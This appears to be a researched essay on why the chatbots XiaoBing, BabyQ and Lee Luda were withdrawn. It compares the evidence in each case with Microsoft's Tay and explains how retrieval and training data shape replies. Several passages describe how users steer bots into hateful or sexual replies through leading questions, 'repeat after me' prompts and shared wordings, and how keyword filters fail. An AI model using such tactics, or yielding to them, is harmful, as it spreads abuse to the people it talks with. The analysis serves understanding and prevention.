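# XiaoBing, BabyQ and Lee Luda: three chatbots withdrawn after Tay

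## The three withdrawals and the question they raise

XiaoBing, BabyQ and Lee Luda are chatbots, programs that exchange messages with people in everyday language. Their operators took them off popular messaging services after users circulated offensive replies. The Chinese bots XiaoBing and BabyQ were withdrawn in August 2017 for unpatriotic answers, and the Korean bot Lee Luda in January 2021 for hateful ones. Each time, journalists compared the case to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had turned abusive on Twitter in March 2016, and the comparison carried the explanation that the public had corrupted the bot. That explanation is plausible for a program that talks to many strangers, but whether it is right depends on how the program works, because a chatbot can produce vile replies without learning anything from its users.

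Microsoft released XiaoBing in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a technical account by its engineers, uses the bot's English name and describes a companion with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, designed to keep people talking. In March 2017 Tencent, a Chinese internet company, added XiaoBing to group chats on its messaging service, QQ. Screenshots later spread of the bot saying that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, was to move to America. XiaoBing was still answering on QQ on Wednesday 2 August, according to BusinessLive's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017), a reprinted Financial Times story. It had gone by the next day, according to Goldkorn's *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room* (2017), which drew on the Chinese and Hong Kong press.

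BabyQ, which appeared as a penguin, arrived on QQ in the same month as XiaoBing, according to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017). Turing Robot, a Beijing company, developed it with Tencent. QQ group owners could install either bot, and Turing Robot's press release, PR Newswire's *Chatbot Economy in China* (2017), recommended BabyQ for weather forecasts and factual questions and XiaoBing for its personality. The charge against BabyQ was blunter than the one against XiaoBing, because BabyQ had reportedly denied loving the Communist Party. It had disappeared from QQ by 2 August. Tencent confirmed both removals but would not explain them, as Li and Jourdan (2017) reported in *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*. In *My China Dream is moving to the United States*, Liu found it unclear whether Tencent had acted on its own initiative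 or on a government order. Turing Robot said it did not know that its bot had gone.

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Complaints soon followed about its slurs against sexual minorities and disabled people, and men traded advice online on how to draw the bot into sexual talk, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Scatter Lab had built Luda from conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messenger, which it had obtained through Science of Love, an earlier app that estimated the affection between partners from their messages. Users of that app objected that they had never properly consented to this use of their messages, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female'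 chatbot*. Scatter Lab announced the suspension on Monday 11 January 2021, and VICE's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning To Talk Like a Racist Asshole* dates the shutdown to the next day.

| Chatbot | Launch | Users | Withdrawal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoBing | May 2014 in China; March 2017 in QQ groups | 100 million in China, by BusinessLive's figure | Off QQ between 2 and 3 August 2017 | Back on QQ at a later date |
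| BabyQ | March 2017 in QQ groups | Unknown | Off QQ by 2 August 2017 | Name in use again by September 2018 |
| Lee Luda | 23 December 2020 on Facebook Messenger | More than 750,000, by The Korea Times' figure | Announced 11 January 2021, shut down 12 January | Undecided as of 15 January 2021 |

The user figures are not directly comparable. XiaoBing had been running for three years and was available on WeChat and Weibo as well as QQ, whereas Luda gained its users in 20 days on a single service.

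The last column needs care too, because a chatbot's name can return without its original system. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* recounts that XiaoBing returned to QQ but later lost its place on WeChat. There is less evidence about BabyQ. In September 2018, Zhang's *微软错失移动时代后 对情感AI与商业的另类反思*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, listed Tencent's BabyQ among the characters built on the same technical framework as XiaoBing. Perhaps Tencent had kept the penguin character and switched to Microsoft's technology. Or perhaps BabyQ had used Microsoft's technology from the start, as one sentence in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* implies, though the other reports contradict this. Scatter Lab promised in January 2021 to build a new database and algorithm from scratch, but had not decided whether to keep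 the name Luda.

### Tay and the explanation it left behind

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an imitation of a young American woman, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users set out to make it abusive, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours, by The Guardian's count. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson blaming "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, then apologised in a blog post and gave an explanation that was also applied to later cases: "A coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." He did not disclose what the vulnerability was. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that some of the offensive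 tweets came from people who had asked Tay to repeat their words, while others were its own. The difference matters because a program that repeats a sentence on request has learned nothing from it. Microsoft's statement is equally consistent with users having lastingly changed the bot and with a crowd having played the same trick on it repeatedly.

Tay offered a ready explanation when the Chinese bots went offline. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, an article for Fortune, recalled Tay and told readers that bots learn from the people they talk to, so "things like this can happen" when those people supply racist material. She offered no evidence that this had happened to XiaoBing or BabyQ. ABC News' *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017) more carefully reported that the cause of the answers was unclear and that learning from the public was one possibility. An analyst at the consultancy Forrester,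 quoted by BusinessLive, called BabyQ's case very similar to Tay's, but his reason was that such systems pick up whatever is available on the internet. This is a different explanation, because it concerns what a developer collects and would apply even if no mischievous user had ever talked to the bot.

The same confusion arose with Luda. VICE likened its fate to Tay's and reported, in the same article, that it had learned to talk from another app's old chat records. Scatter Lab added to the confusion by calling Luda "a childlike AI who has just started talking with people", which suggests an innocent corrupted by the people it talked to. So "it learned from people" can mean that the bot's users taught it, or that its makers trained it on the words of people who had never talked to it. The two readings place the fault differently and call for different repairs. If users taught the bot, the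 company has to guard what it takes in after release, but if the company's own material was bad, the company has to clean that material, because banning troublemakers would not fix the problem.

### Four routes from people's words to a chatbot's reply

To tell these stories apart, one needs to know where a chatbot's sentences come from. There are two basic designs. A retrieval-based chatbot searches a stored collection for existing sentences that suit the user's message, ranks them and sends one of the best.

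A generative chatbot composes its answer word by word, using a statistical model of which word is likely to come next. The developer trains that model on a large body of text, so the bot can produce new sentences that keep the habits of the people who wrote the text.

The designs can live in one product, as they did in XiaoBing by Zhou and colleagues' account. Between them they leave four routes by which people's words can reach a chatbot's output:

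1. Training data is the text from which the developer sets a model's parameters before release. Example: a developer trains a bot on a forum whose members sneer at cyclists, and on its first morning the bot sneers at a cyclist.
2. A response database is the store of sentences from which a retrieval-based chatbot chooses. Example: a stranger once typed "never trust a dentist", and years later the bot sends those very words to a user with toothache.
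3. Learning after release is any change to the model or its response database that comes from conversations with its users. Example: hundreds of users tell the bot on Monday that Leeds is in Wales, and on Tuesday it passes this on to a newcomer.
4. Steering means leading a chatbot to a particular answer within one conversation, with no lasting change to the system. Example: a user types "repeat after me, the mayor is a crook", and the bot obliges.

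One user of a chatbot can change what it tells another only if the bot learns after release. Training data and a response database affect every user, but they contain text written before release, and users' chats don't change them unless the developer updates them, which developers often do. If a company adds its bot's conversations to the response database, as Microsoft did with XiaoBing, the bot may later repeat one user's words to another. This counts as learning after release even if nobody retrains a model.

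Steering affects only the conversation in which it happens, though more people may see the result. Tay replied in public and the QQ bots replied in group chats, so onlookers could read an answer that one person had engineered, and screenshots could spread it further. The onlookers would see an offensive bot, but if they started their own conversation and asked an innocent question, they would get the same answer as if the steering had never happened.

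Whether anyone acted maliciously is a separate question from the route by which a chatbot learned harmful behavior. Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in data that a system will learn from, before or after release. A thousand people who abuse a bot that never updates have not poisoned it, however well they coordinate. Ordinary users can degrade a bot that does update without meaning any harm, just by talking to it as they talk to each other.

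The routes can also combine, which makes the claim that "the users did it" harder to judge than it looks. Suppose a user goads a retrieval-based bot with a leading question and it replies with a slur. The user steered the bot, but the slur was in the database because the company put it there or failed to remove it. A reasonable test is whether the bot would have given the same answer on the day of its release to someone who asked the question plainly. If so, its later users did not cause the answer.

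For each of the three bots, the question is therefore whether users caused its offending answers, by which route, and what evidence would show it. This question covers only what the bots said, so it excludes two of the complaints about Luda. The men who sent Luda sexual messages were responsible for their own conduct whether or not the bot changed, and Scatter Lab was responsible for the use of private chats.

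Each route should leave different evidence. The best evidence of learning after release would be that unconnected people asked the same question in fresh conversations and got an inoffensive answer early in the bot's life but an offensive one later. The developer's records could rule this route out if they showed that the company never fed users' conversations back into the system. The sign of a response database is that unconnected users receive the same odd sentence word for word, and an inspector with access could look the sentence up. Training data is harder to identify as the source, because a generative model seldom needs to copy the text it was trained on. Checking it would require an untouched copy of the model as it stood at release and a search of its training text for the same opinions.

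Checking whether the user steered the chatbot requires the whole conversation, including anything the user typed before the screenshot begins, and a second attempt without that prompting. A single cropped screenshot is consistent with all four routes, and also with forgery unless the operator's logs confirm it.

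## What screenshots and press reports show about XiaoBing and BabyQ

The public record of what XiaoBing and BabyQ told people on QQ is small: a few screenshots, some questions people asked the bots on or after the day the story broke, and many retellings.

PR Newswire described the bots' job on QQ as helping to run a group and liven up its conversation. In April 2017, a month after the launch, the official China News Service called the bots all the rage. According to the BBC's account of that article, they could talk about the weather and horoscopes and had ready answers to light-hearted questions. When a user asked BabyQ whether it had eaten, for example, it replied that it had no appetite. The agency also warned, about three months before the bots were removed, that they could be "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack". The BBC does not say what sort of attack the agency meant or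 whether anyone had already tried one.

On 27 July Turing Robot was still advertising BabyQ's presence in QQ groups. Chinese media first reported the removal three days later, according to Mothership's *Rogue chatbots removed in China after giving “unpatriotic” answers* (2019). (The article evidently dates from 2017, since it refers to that autumn's Party Congress as upcoming.) The Financial Times found BabyQ missing from QQ on Wednesday 2 August. Tencent may have acted earlier, though The Register's *Off-messenger* (2017) reports that both bots were available until Wednesday. Goldkorn noted that by Thursday the Chinese portal Sina had reported that both were suspended for an unknown period. Liu reproduced a QQ notice telling XiaoBing's users that the service was under maintenance.

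### The reported exchanges

The reports describe eight exchanges, all of them short.

| Subject put to the bot | Reported reply | Bot | Where the reply appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it loved the Communist Party | "No" | BabyQ | Weibo screenshot; test version on Turing Robot's website |
| The slogan "Long live the Communist Party" | Could so corrupt and useless a system live long? | BabyQ | Screenshot in Apple Daily |
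| Whether democracy is good | Democracy is necessary | BabyQ | Screenshot in Apple Daily |
| What patriotism is | Remaining willing to be Chinese despite corruption, rising taxes and oppression | BabyQ | Screenshot online |
| Whether Taiwan is part of China | It did not know yet | BabyQ's test version | Turing Robot's website |
| Its China dream | Going to America | XiaoBing (BabyQ in one report) | Weibo screenshot |
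| The Chinese dream | "A daydream and a nightmare" | XiaoBing | Social media post |
| Patriotism | It had its period and wanted a rest | XiaoBing | Financial Times report, 2 August |

BabyQ's "No" has the best support, because it appeared in two places. *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party* (Oppenheim, 2017) attributes it to a screenshot on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and Li and Jourdan cite posts that place the exchange on QQ. The Financial Times, as reprinted by BusinessLive, instead attributes it to a test version of the bot on Turing Robot's website. *Chinese Firm Reins in Rogue Chatbots After Unpatriotic Chatter* (Hincks) reports that this version was still running on Wednesday, by which time BabyQ had gone from QQ. The two sightings may not be independent. According to BusinessLive's subheading, "a user" typed the question on the test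 site, and that user could have been a member of the public who then posted the result.

The reply to "Long live the Communist Party" has weaker support. It came from screenshots in the Taiwan edition of Apple Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper, and Li and Jourdan wrote that Reuters could not verify them. The English versions differ mostly because each outlet made its own translation. Li and Jourdan give "a corrupt and useless political system", and Mothership gives "corrupt and inept politics". Radio Free Asia also changed the prompt. In its version someone asks BabyQ whether it agrees with the slogan, which invites an opinion more directly than Mothership's translation of the screenshot, where the user simply exclaims it.

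BabyQ's definition of patriotism is the longest and most literary of the replies. In Mothership's translation, it lists "naked officials", crony capitalism, rising taxes and the oppression of ordinary people, and concludes that patriotism is being willing to remain a Chinese national despite all this. Radio Free Asia's version makes clear that a naked official is one who has sent his family and assets abroad. In Shanghaiist's *Opinionated chatbot removed by Tencent* (2017), the patriot accepts heavy taxes and collusion "without complaint", a phrase that is in neither of the other translations.

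The reports disagree about which bot said what in only one case. Radio Free Asia attributes the China dream remark to BabyQ, as a wish "to emigrate to the United States". The Financial Times, Reuters and Liu attribute it to XiaoBing, as does Mothership, which labels the speaker in each screenshot it translates. XiaoBing almost certainly made the remark. Radio Free Asia names both bots at the start but writes the rest of its report as if there were only BabyQ.

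Retellings also changed how the exchanges were connected. BusinessLive reports XiaoBing's wish to go to America from a screenshot, and its excuse that it was having its period as a separate reply on Wednesday. Shanghaiist presents them as one conversation, so XiaoBing seems to make an unpatriotic remark and then dodge the follow-up questions. It also counts the reply about Taiwan among the conversations that spread and forced Tencent to act. But the Financial Times got that reply from Turing Robot's website on Wednesday, when BabyQ was already missing from QQ, so it can't have been a reason for the removal. The reply, "I don't know yet", is also not very unpatriotic, and looks like a bot's default when it has no answer. BusinessLive and Fox News both mention unpatriotic replies about the South China Sea, but neither quotes one.

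### One removal or two

The earliest reports said that Tencent had removed only one bot. According to BusinessLive, BabyQ was gone but XiaoBing was still accessible on QQ, "complete with off-message responses". Fox News carried a Sky News story, based on the same reporting, that says the same. Shanghaiist's headline mentions one chatbot, and XiaoBing appears only further down in the text. However, Hincks and The Register cite the Financial Times for the removal of both, which suggests that the newspaper updated its story. BusinessLive's reprint appeared on 5 August but describes the situation on Wednesday, before Tencent had commented, so sorting the reports by publication date is misleading.

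These accounts are consistent if Tencent removed BabyQ first and XiaoBing shortly afterwards. Mothership's date of 30 July can then be correct for BabyQ but not for XiaoBing, which was still answering on QQ three days later. Hincks's report that XiaoBing was accessible on Thursday seems to conflict with this, but he does not name the service, and XiaoBing also ran on WeChat and Weibo, where its removal from QQ would not have affected it.

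The reports came to state more firmly than their evidence allowed that Tencent removed the bots because of their answers. Li and Jourdan wrote that the pair "have been taken offline", without saying who decided this. Another version of the agency's story, Reuters' *Chinese rebel chatbots BabyQ and XiaoBing re-educated after rogue rants* (2017), opens with "China has taken down two online robots", which presents the removal as an act of state. Shanghaiist wrote that Tencent had been "forced" to act but did not say by whom. Radio Free Asia relayed but did not confirm online reports that the internet police had called BabyQ's programmers in to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning. Liu's 2017 report in the South China Morning Post left open whether the company or the government was behind the removals, but a later article in the same newspaper states as fact that Tencent "wasn't pleased"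 with XiaoBing's China dream and then pulled both bots.

The bots' answers are still the most plausible reason Tencent removed them. It did so while the screenshots were circulating, and it spoke of making improvements. Qiao Mu, a censorship expert whom Liu interviewed, was not surprised, because "companies don't want to get into trouble". The evidence for this explanation is stronger for BabyQ than for XiaoBing. Tencent left XiaoBing running after removing BabyQ, although the China dream screenshot was already on Weibo by then or appeared soon after. Tencent may have removed XiaoBing for that remark, or because the press had started to write about both bots.

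### What the companies said

Reporters could not at first reach Tencent. On Wednesday, according to Hincks, it issued a statement that "independent third party companies" provided the chatbot services, which it was adjusting and would resume after improvements. IBTimes UK's *Anti-government messages lead to deactivation of Chinese chatbots* relays much the same statement from the Telegraph. A spokeswoman later told Reuters that both bots were offline "to undergo adjustments". The phrase about third parties somewhat distanced Tencent from the bots' answers, but it describes XiaoBing more accurately than BabyQ, which Tencent had helped to develop.

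Turing Robot declined to comment to Oppenheim and did not answer Reuters or The Register. Its representative did speak to Liu, and said that the company treated all political questions as sensitive, along with violence and sex, and that its database held more than 100,000 sensitive words. He said the company had censored such questions since it launched its chatbots, without instructions from the government. If so, BabyQ should never have answered a plain "No" to a question containing the words "Communist Party". Perhaps the list had gaps, or the filter was not running on the QQ bot and the test site. Liu's article gives no explanation from the company.

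Microsoft had explained itself over Tay, but it did not immediately reply to Reuters about XiaoBing, and it did not reply to The Register before publication. Darrow could not reach the company either.

In the statements the press reported that week, none of the three companies confirmed the screenshots or called them fake. Nor did any of them say where the answers had come from or whether the government had asked for the removals. They didn't blame the users either, although that excuse was available after Tay.

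### Who said that users had taught the bots

Outsiders made the claim, at first by comparing the bots with Tay. BusinessLive's text, the earliest of these reports in substance, attributes the bots' behaviour to a flaw in deep learning, the technique of training layered statistical models on large amounts of data. It states that "machines, like children, learn from people", but does not specify which people. The Forrester analyst it then quotes meant the internet at large, and Hincks used the same quotation to argue that pranksters were not solely to blame.

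Radio Free Asia's report of 3 August is the first of these to name the bot's own users as a possible source of its answers. It quotes Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur in Shenzhen, who thought that BabyQ's answers probably reflected data from outside the government's controls and could have come from people it had chatted with. He reasoned that any bot that talks to a million people will start to build its own knowledge base. Radio Free Asia mentions no connection between Zhang and either bot, and he gave no example of an answer that had changed.

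Zhang expected a bot that learned from so many people to arrive at "universal values" such as freedom and democracy, so he did not regard this as corruption either. An unnamed developer in Beijing similarly told Liu that chatbots learn from the internet and that "whatever it says reflects what we truly think". Saying that a bot had learned from people was an accusation against the public in Tay's case, but closer to a compliment in the case of BabyQ and XiaoBing. Zhang and the developer were both drawing a moral from the bots' answers, without inside knowledge of how the bots had come to give them.

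By 4 August the general press had raised the idea as a possibility, in Darrow's article and the ABC News report. SiliconANGLE's *Tencent shuts down rogue chatbots for badmouthing China’s government* (2017), published the same day, appears to supply the missing evidence. It says the bots "worked well at first, but then they took an odd turn", a change that learning after release would produce. But SiliconANGLE credits Reuters for the exchange it then describes, and Li and Jourdan's Reuters report mentions no earlier period of good behaviour. Radio Free Asia also calls the answers recent, but this may mean only that people had recently posted them.

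The BBC reports a similar but separate charge against users. It cites media outside state control as saying that Tencent's bots could not handle tricky political conversation and so became a target for mischievous people. If so, those people were steering the bots.

### How much the screenshots can settle

A genuine screenshot shows that a bot gave a certain answer at least once. BabyQ very likely did answer "No", since the Financial Times reported the same answer from the developer's own website. The other replies are probably genuine too. Tencent ran the service, so it was well placed to check them and had every reason to expose a forgery. Its silence is only weak confirmation, because a cautious company might also withdraw a bot over an embarrassing fake. The number of outlets that printed an exchange adds little evidence, because most were copying the Financial Times, the Telegraph or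 Apple Daily.

The screenshots don't show how often a bot gave such answers. Suppose a bot says something unpatriotic once in every thousand replies about the Party, and ten thousand people ask it about the Party. About ten of them will get an answer worth posting, and the rest will post nothing. A bot that was unpatriotic every time could leave much the same handful of pictures on Weibo. The reports give two different replies from XiaoBing about the Chinese dream, so its answers did vary, and a user who got a dull one could have asked again until a more interesting one came.

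The exchanges are evidence against the crudest form of steering, since none of the replies reported from QQ repeats the user's words, as some of Tay's tweets did. The person who wrote "Long live the Communist Party" was apparently voicing support, and BabyQ contradicted him. The question "Do you love the Communist Party?" does not supply its answer. A user could still have prepared the bot with earlier messages that the screenshot leaves out. This is less plausible for the "No" reply, given the website test, though no report states that the test began with a fresh conversation.

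If the "No" was neither forged nor steered, it may have been in the system from the start, or users may have put it there. In the first case, Turing Robot's staff may have written some answers by hand, as someone evidently did for the question about eating. According to the BBC, a former Tencent employee told Apple Daily that the developers had clearly had universal values in mind and not "Chinese characteristics". He seems to have inferred this from the answers, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's list of 100,000 sensitive words. Text collected from the open internet is a more likely source, at least for the definition of patriotism. With its list of grievances and its punchline, that reply reads like a joke somebody wrote to be shared. Finding the same sentence on a Chinese website from before March 2017 would be strong evidence that BabyQ had copied it, though a user could also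 have pasted it into a chat. None of these reports mentions a search for an earlier copy.

Showing that users had changed BabyQ would require its answer to the same question from soon after the launch. Somebody may well have asked it about the Party during its roughly four months in QQ groups and received a harmless reply, but the only early answer in the reports is about its appetite. XiaoBing would require an even older answer, because it had been talking to the Chinese public since 2014 and could have picked up its reply about the China dream long before it came to QQ.

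## What the technical accounts say each bot learned from

Developers' and regulators' descriptions of a chatbot can answer questions that screenshots leave open. Luda is the best documented of the three, largely because a regulator investigated it. Microsoft published a long paper on XiaoBing, but only after the QQ episode. Turing Robot disclosed almost nothing about BabyQ.

### From KakaoTalk to Luda's replies

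On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued its decision on Scatter Lab, finding that Luda's sentences came from two of the company's earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석* (Park, 2021) summarises the findings for lawyers. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that users of Science of Love, a dating app, submitted excerpts of their KakaoTalk conversations and got advice in return. Scatter Lab kept the conversations and used them to develop and run Luda between February 2020 and January 2021. The PIPC held that the consent Scatter Lab relied on was invalid.

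The company trained a model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users. From the same conversations, it also stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, the group Luda was meant to belong to, as the response database. When someone wrote to Luda on Facebook, the system selected one of those sentences and sent it. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English summary of the decision, gives the same figures and describes the same design.

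Less information is available about the model itself. *이루다 Overview* (2023), a set of slides from a language-processing laboratory at Hanyang University, describes a 2019 model called Dialogue-BERT. BERT is a type of model, introduced by Google, that learns by restoring words hidden from it in a text. Most such models train on encyclopaedias and news. The slides contrast a Wikipedia entry on a sixteenth-century admiral with a KakaoTalk exchange in which two hungry friends agree to go for rice cakes, and report that training on dialogue alone worked best. Dialogue-BERT also received markers showing where the speaker changed. The slides mainly concern the Luda that Scatter Lab released in 2022, so they are only indirect evidence about the 2020 bot.

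The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) points to the same kind of model. It reported that Luda was believed to use "mesh autoencoders", a Google technology. This is probably a garbled version of "masked autoencoder", which is a fair description of BERT. Such models are good at judging whether one piece of text fits another but poor at writing new text, so they suit a bot that selects its replies. Scatter Lab also distinguished the stored sentences from the model when it announced on 15 January 2021 that it would discard both the database and the "deep learning conversation model" (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*).

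Reports of the training data's size vary more than tenfold. The PIPC's figure is 9.4 billion sentences. The Korea Herald gave 10 billion messages, and Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) gave 10 billion "conversations", which is the right number with the wrong unit. The 10 billion is most likely the PIPC's 9.4 billion rounded up. Lee, in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, attributed a figure of "some 100 billion" messages to the developers, which is almost certainly a translation error. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million (*eok*), so 10 billion is "100 eok", which is easily mistaken for 100 billion. The lower figures are also more plausible when divided among 600,000 users. A total of 9.4 billion messages comes to about 15,700 per user, which a couple exchanging 100 messages a day would produce in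 about five months, while 100 billion would require some 167,000 per user.

### The selection rule

Naver, a Korean internet company, calls this design "response selection" in an engineering post, CLOVA (2022), and contrasts it with response generation. The rule can be put in a line of notation. Let c be the recent conversation, R the response database, and s(c, r) the score the trained model gives to a stored sentence r as a continuation of c. The bot then sends

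reply = argmax s(c, r), over all r in R

which means the sentence in R with the highest score.

There are ways to score 100 million sentences quickly for every message. In *Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots*, Swanson, Yu and colleagues propose a "dual encoder" for a customer-facing system that chooses from a fixed list of permitted replies. One part of such a model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, another does the same for each stored sentence, and the score measures how well the two lists match. The developer can compute the lists for the stored sentences in advance. The PIPC's findings establish only that Luda selected a stored sentence, so the rule above is a simplification. The real system may have drawn up a shortlist before scoring, or varied its choice among the best few.

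A user supplies part of c by typing, but Scatter Lab determined both R and s. A user who steered Luda therefore did not change the database or the scores for anyone else.

Users would have had a lasting influence if the company had fed their messages back into the system. It could have added the messages to R. SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002 that Zhou and colleagues name as an inspiration for XiaoBing, openly lets users teach it replies in this way. Alternatively, the company could have left R unchanged and retrained the scoring model on the chats. A nasty sentence already in R that used to rank fiftieth for a given question might then have come first.

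Because R was fixed, Luda could send only sentences that someone had already typed on KakaoTalk. Reports of private details in its answers are consistent with this. Kim reports that Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers of app users. A month earlier, Yonhap reported only that "some" people claimed to have seen names and banks in its answers. A generative model can also reproduce such details if it has memorised them, but a retrieval-based chatbot only has to select the sentence that contains them.

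Scatter Lab said its algorithms had erased real names but missed some, depending on the context. The PIPC found that the company had not deleted or encrypted any names, telephone numbers or addresses when it trained the model. Both can be true if the company filtered only the response database, from which a leftover name could reach a user directly.

Luda's hateful remarks were not necessarily hateful when someone first typed them. When a user mentioned lesbians, Luda replied, in The Korea Herald's translation, "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy." The sentence doesn't mention lesbians, and its original author could have been writing about cockroaches. If so, it became offensive only when the model matched it to a new question. A filter that searched the database for slurs would have missed it, and so would a person reading the database line by line. The fault would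 then lie in the model's scores, or in the lack of a check on the question and answer together.

### Why rare sentences turn up often

As an invented example, suppose a response database contains 100 million sentences and 1 in 10,000 is hateful, or 10,000 in total. A filter that catches 90% of them would still leave 1,000.

The bot chooses the stored sentence that best fits the conversation, so the risk of a hateful reply depends on how many of the sentences that fit well are hateful. Suppose a user asks what the bot thinks of lesbians, and 400 stored sentences would make a sensible answer, 40 of them hateful. Even a random choice among those 400 would produce a hateful reply one time in ten. A random choice among all the stored sentences would produce one only about one time in 100,000. At that rate, a user who received 100 replies a day would wait on average about 1,000 days to see a hateful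 one, and the company's testers might chat for weeks and find none.

A leading question narrows the choice of replies further. Between friends, "Don't you find them creepy?" often gets a "yes, totally". A model trained on billions of friendly messages has probably learned to score agreement highly, so hateful sentences that agree with the user move up the ranking. The user can therefore get one of the worst sentences in the database as a reply without having added anything to it.

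A keyword filter removes sentences that contain known slurs but leaves those that express contempt in ordinary words. Luda's filter had this weakness. Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, said the company had set Luda not to accept certain keywords and expressions, but that keyword filtering could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

If 750,000 people, about as many users as Luda had, each received 100 replies, the bot would send 75 million, and even random selection would produce about 750 hateful ones. Some users would therefore see one without looking for it. A bot with a fixed R and s also tends to give the same answer to the same conversation, so once one user finds a wording that draws a hateful reply, others can copy it and get the same result. As the wording spreads among users, the bot can appear to outsiders to have picked up a growing bad habit, even though it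 hasn't changed.

### Whether Luda learned from its Facebook users

Press reports contradict each other on whether Luda learned from its users. *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*, a Korea Herald article of 12 January 2021 carried by the Korean web portal Daum, states without giving a source that Luda's machine learning "was fed with users' interactions", including homophobic ones. Lee writes that users described online how they had "trained" Luda to talk about sex. The users may well have believed this, because a bot that takes account of the conversation so far does become more compliant as the conversation goes on, but this is steering rather than training.

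The contrary evidence comes from the company. On 8 January, three days before he announced the suspension, Kim Jong-yoon answered the public's questions on the development team's blog. According to The Korea Herald, he rejected the comparison with Tay and said that Luda would "not immediately apply" its conversations with users to its learning system. The company would give Luda suitable learning signals step by step, so that it could tell acceptable from unacceptable talk. He planned to use the hostile messages as training material and to apply "the first results" within the first quarter of 2021.

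If the first results were still to come on 8 January, no version of Luda retrained on Facebook chats had reached users by then. Luda was offline by 12 January, so the retraining could have affected users only if Scatter Lab had brought the plan forward by weeks during the scandal.

Kim had a motive for saying this, since he was defending a service that was still running and wanted to reassure people that the abuse would have no lasting effect on it. But the statement was also inconvenient for Scatter Lab, because it meant the company could not blame users for corrupting the bot, and its own data became the likely source of what Luda said. The PIPC traced the response database to KakaoTalk and mentioned no additions from Facebook, which is consistent with Kim's account. This support is weaker than it looks, because the PIPC was investigating the use of the apps' private data and had no particular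 reason to ask whether Luda was learning from its own chats.

Luda therefore probably learned nothing from its Facebook users before the suspension. Someone independent could confirm this from Scatter Lab's logs, but until then the conclusion rests mainly on the chief executive's word.

### XiaoBing and its own past conversations

By contrast, Microsoft's engineers state openly that XiaoBing reuses its conversations with the public. Their paper describes three sources of possible replies.

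XiaoBing's main source of replies is a database of messages paired with responses. Microsoft began with human conversations from social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and news comments. After the launch in May 2014, it also collected XiaoBing's own conversations with users, which had supplied more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. For each new message, the system retrieves up to 400 candidate replies from this database. It can retrieve up to 400 more from a store of single sentences taken from public lectures and from quotations in the news. A generative model trained on the database of pairs composes up to 20 more.

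Zhou and colleagues report that 70% of XiaoBing's responses come from "her own past conversations". Users did not necessarily write all of those responses, because the paper doesn't specify whether Microsoft stored the bot's responses to users, users' responses to the bot, or both. Storing the bot's responses would lead it to repeat itself, while storing users' responses would let it reuse one person's words in reply to someone else.

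How much users could influence the bot depended on whose responses Microsoft stored. If it stored only the bot's own, their content would still have come from the internet text, the lectures or the generative model, and users would mainly have affected which messages those responses were paired with. If it also stored users' responses, a joke that someone typed to XiaoBing in 2015 could have appeared in a QQ group in 2017, whether or not its author meant any harm.

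XiaoBing uses a ranking model to choose among its candidates, rather than the simple rule used for Luda. The model scores each candidate on how well it fits the latest message, the whole conversation and the bot's persona. If a candidate comes from a stored pair, the model also compares the user's message with the one that the candidate originally answered. The system then picks at random among the candidates that score above a set threshold. This would explain why people on QQ got more than one answer about the Chinese dream.

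The ranking model learned from about 50,000 dialogues that people had rated on a three-point scale. A reply earned 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would keep it going, and 2 if it suited the persona and would delight the user. Microsoft judged the whole bot by the average number of turns in a conversation. *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, an overview from January 2018, likewise presents such bots as serving people's need for communication, affection and belonging. None of this would train the ranking model to prefer a politically safe answer, so a cheeky remark about moving to America could easily have earned a 2.

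Political safety thus depended on the filters. Microsoft removed pairs that contained personal information, garbled code, spelling mistakes or "inappropriate content", and kept only those that suited the persona. If a user's message contained something improper, the system could use a reply written by an editor, such as a suggestion to change the subject. XiaoBing's excuse that it was having its period could have been one of these replies, but it could equally have come from the database. Zhou and colleagues do not define "inappropriate". Their examples elsewhere in the paper are swearing and bullying, and they don't mention politics.

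They also concede that such filters are limited, because even a plain "Yes" can offend in the wrong context. The same is true of BabyQ's "No", a word no company could delete from a chatbot's vocabulary.

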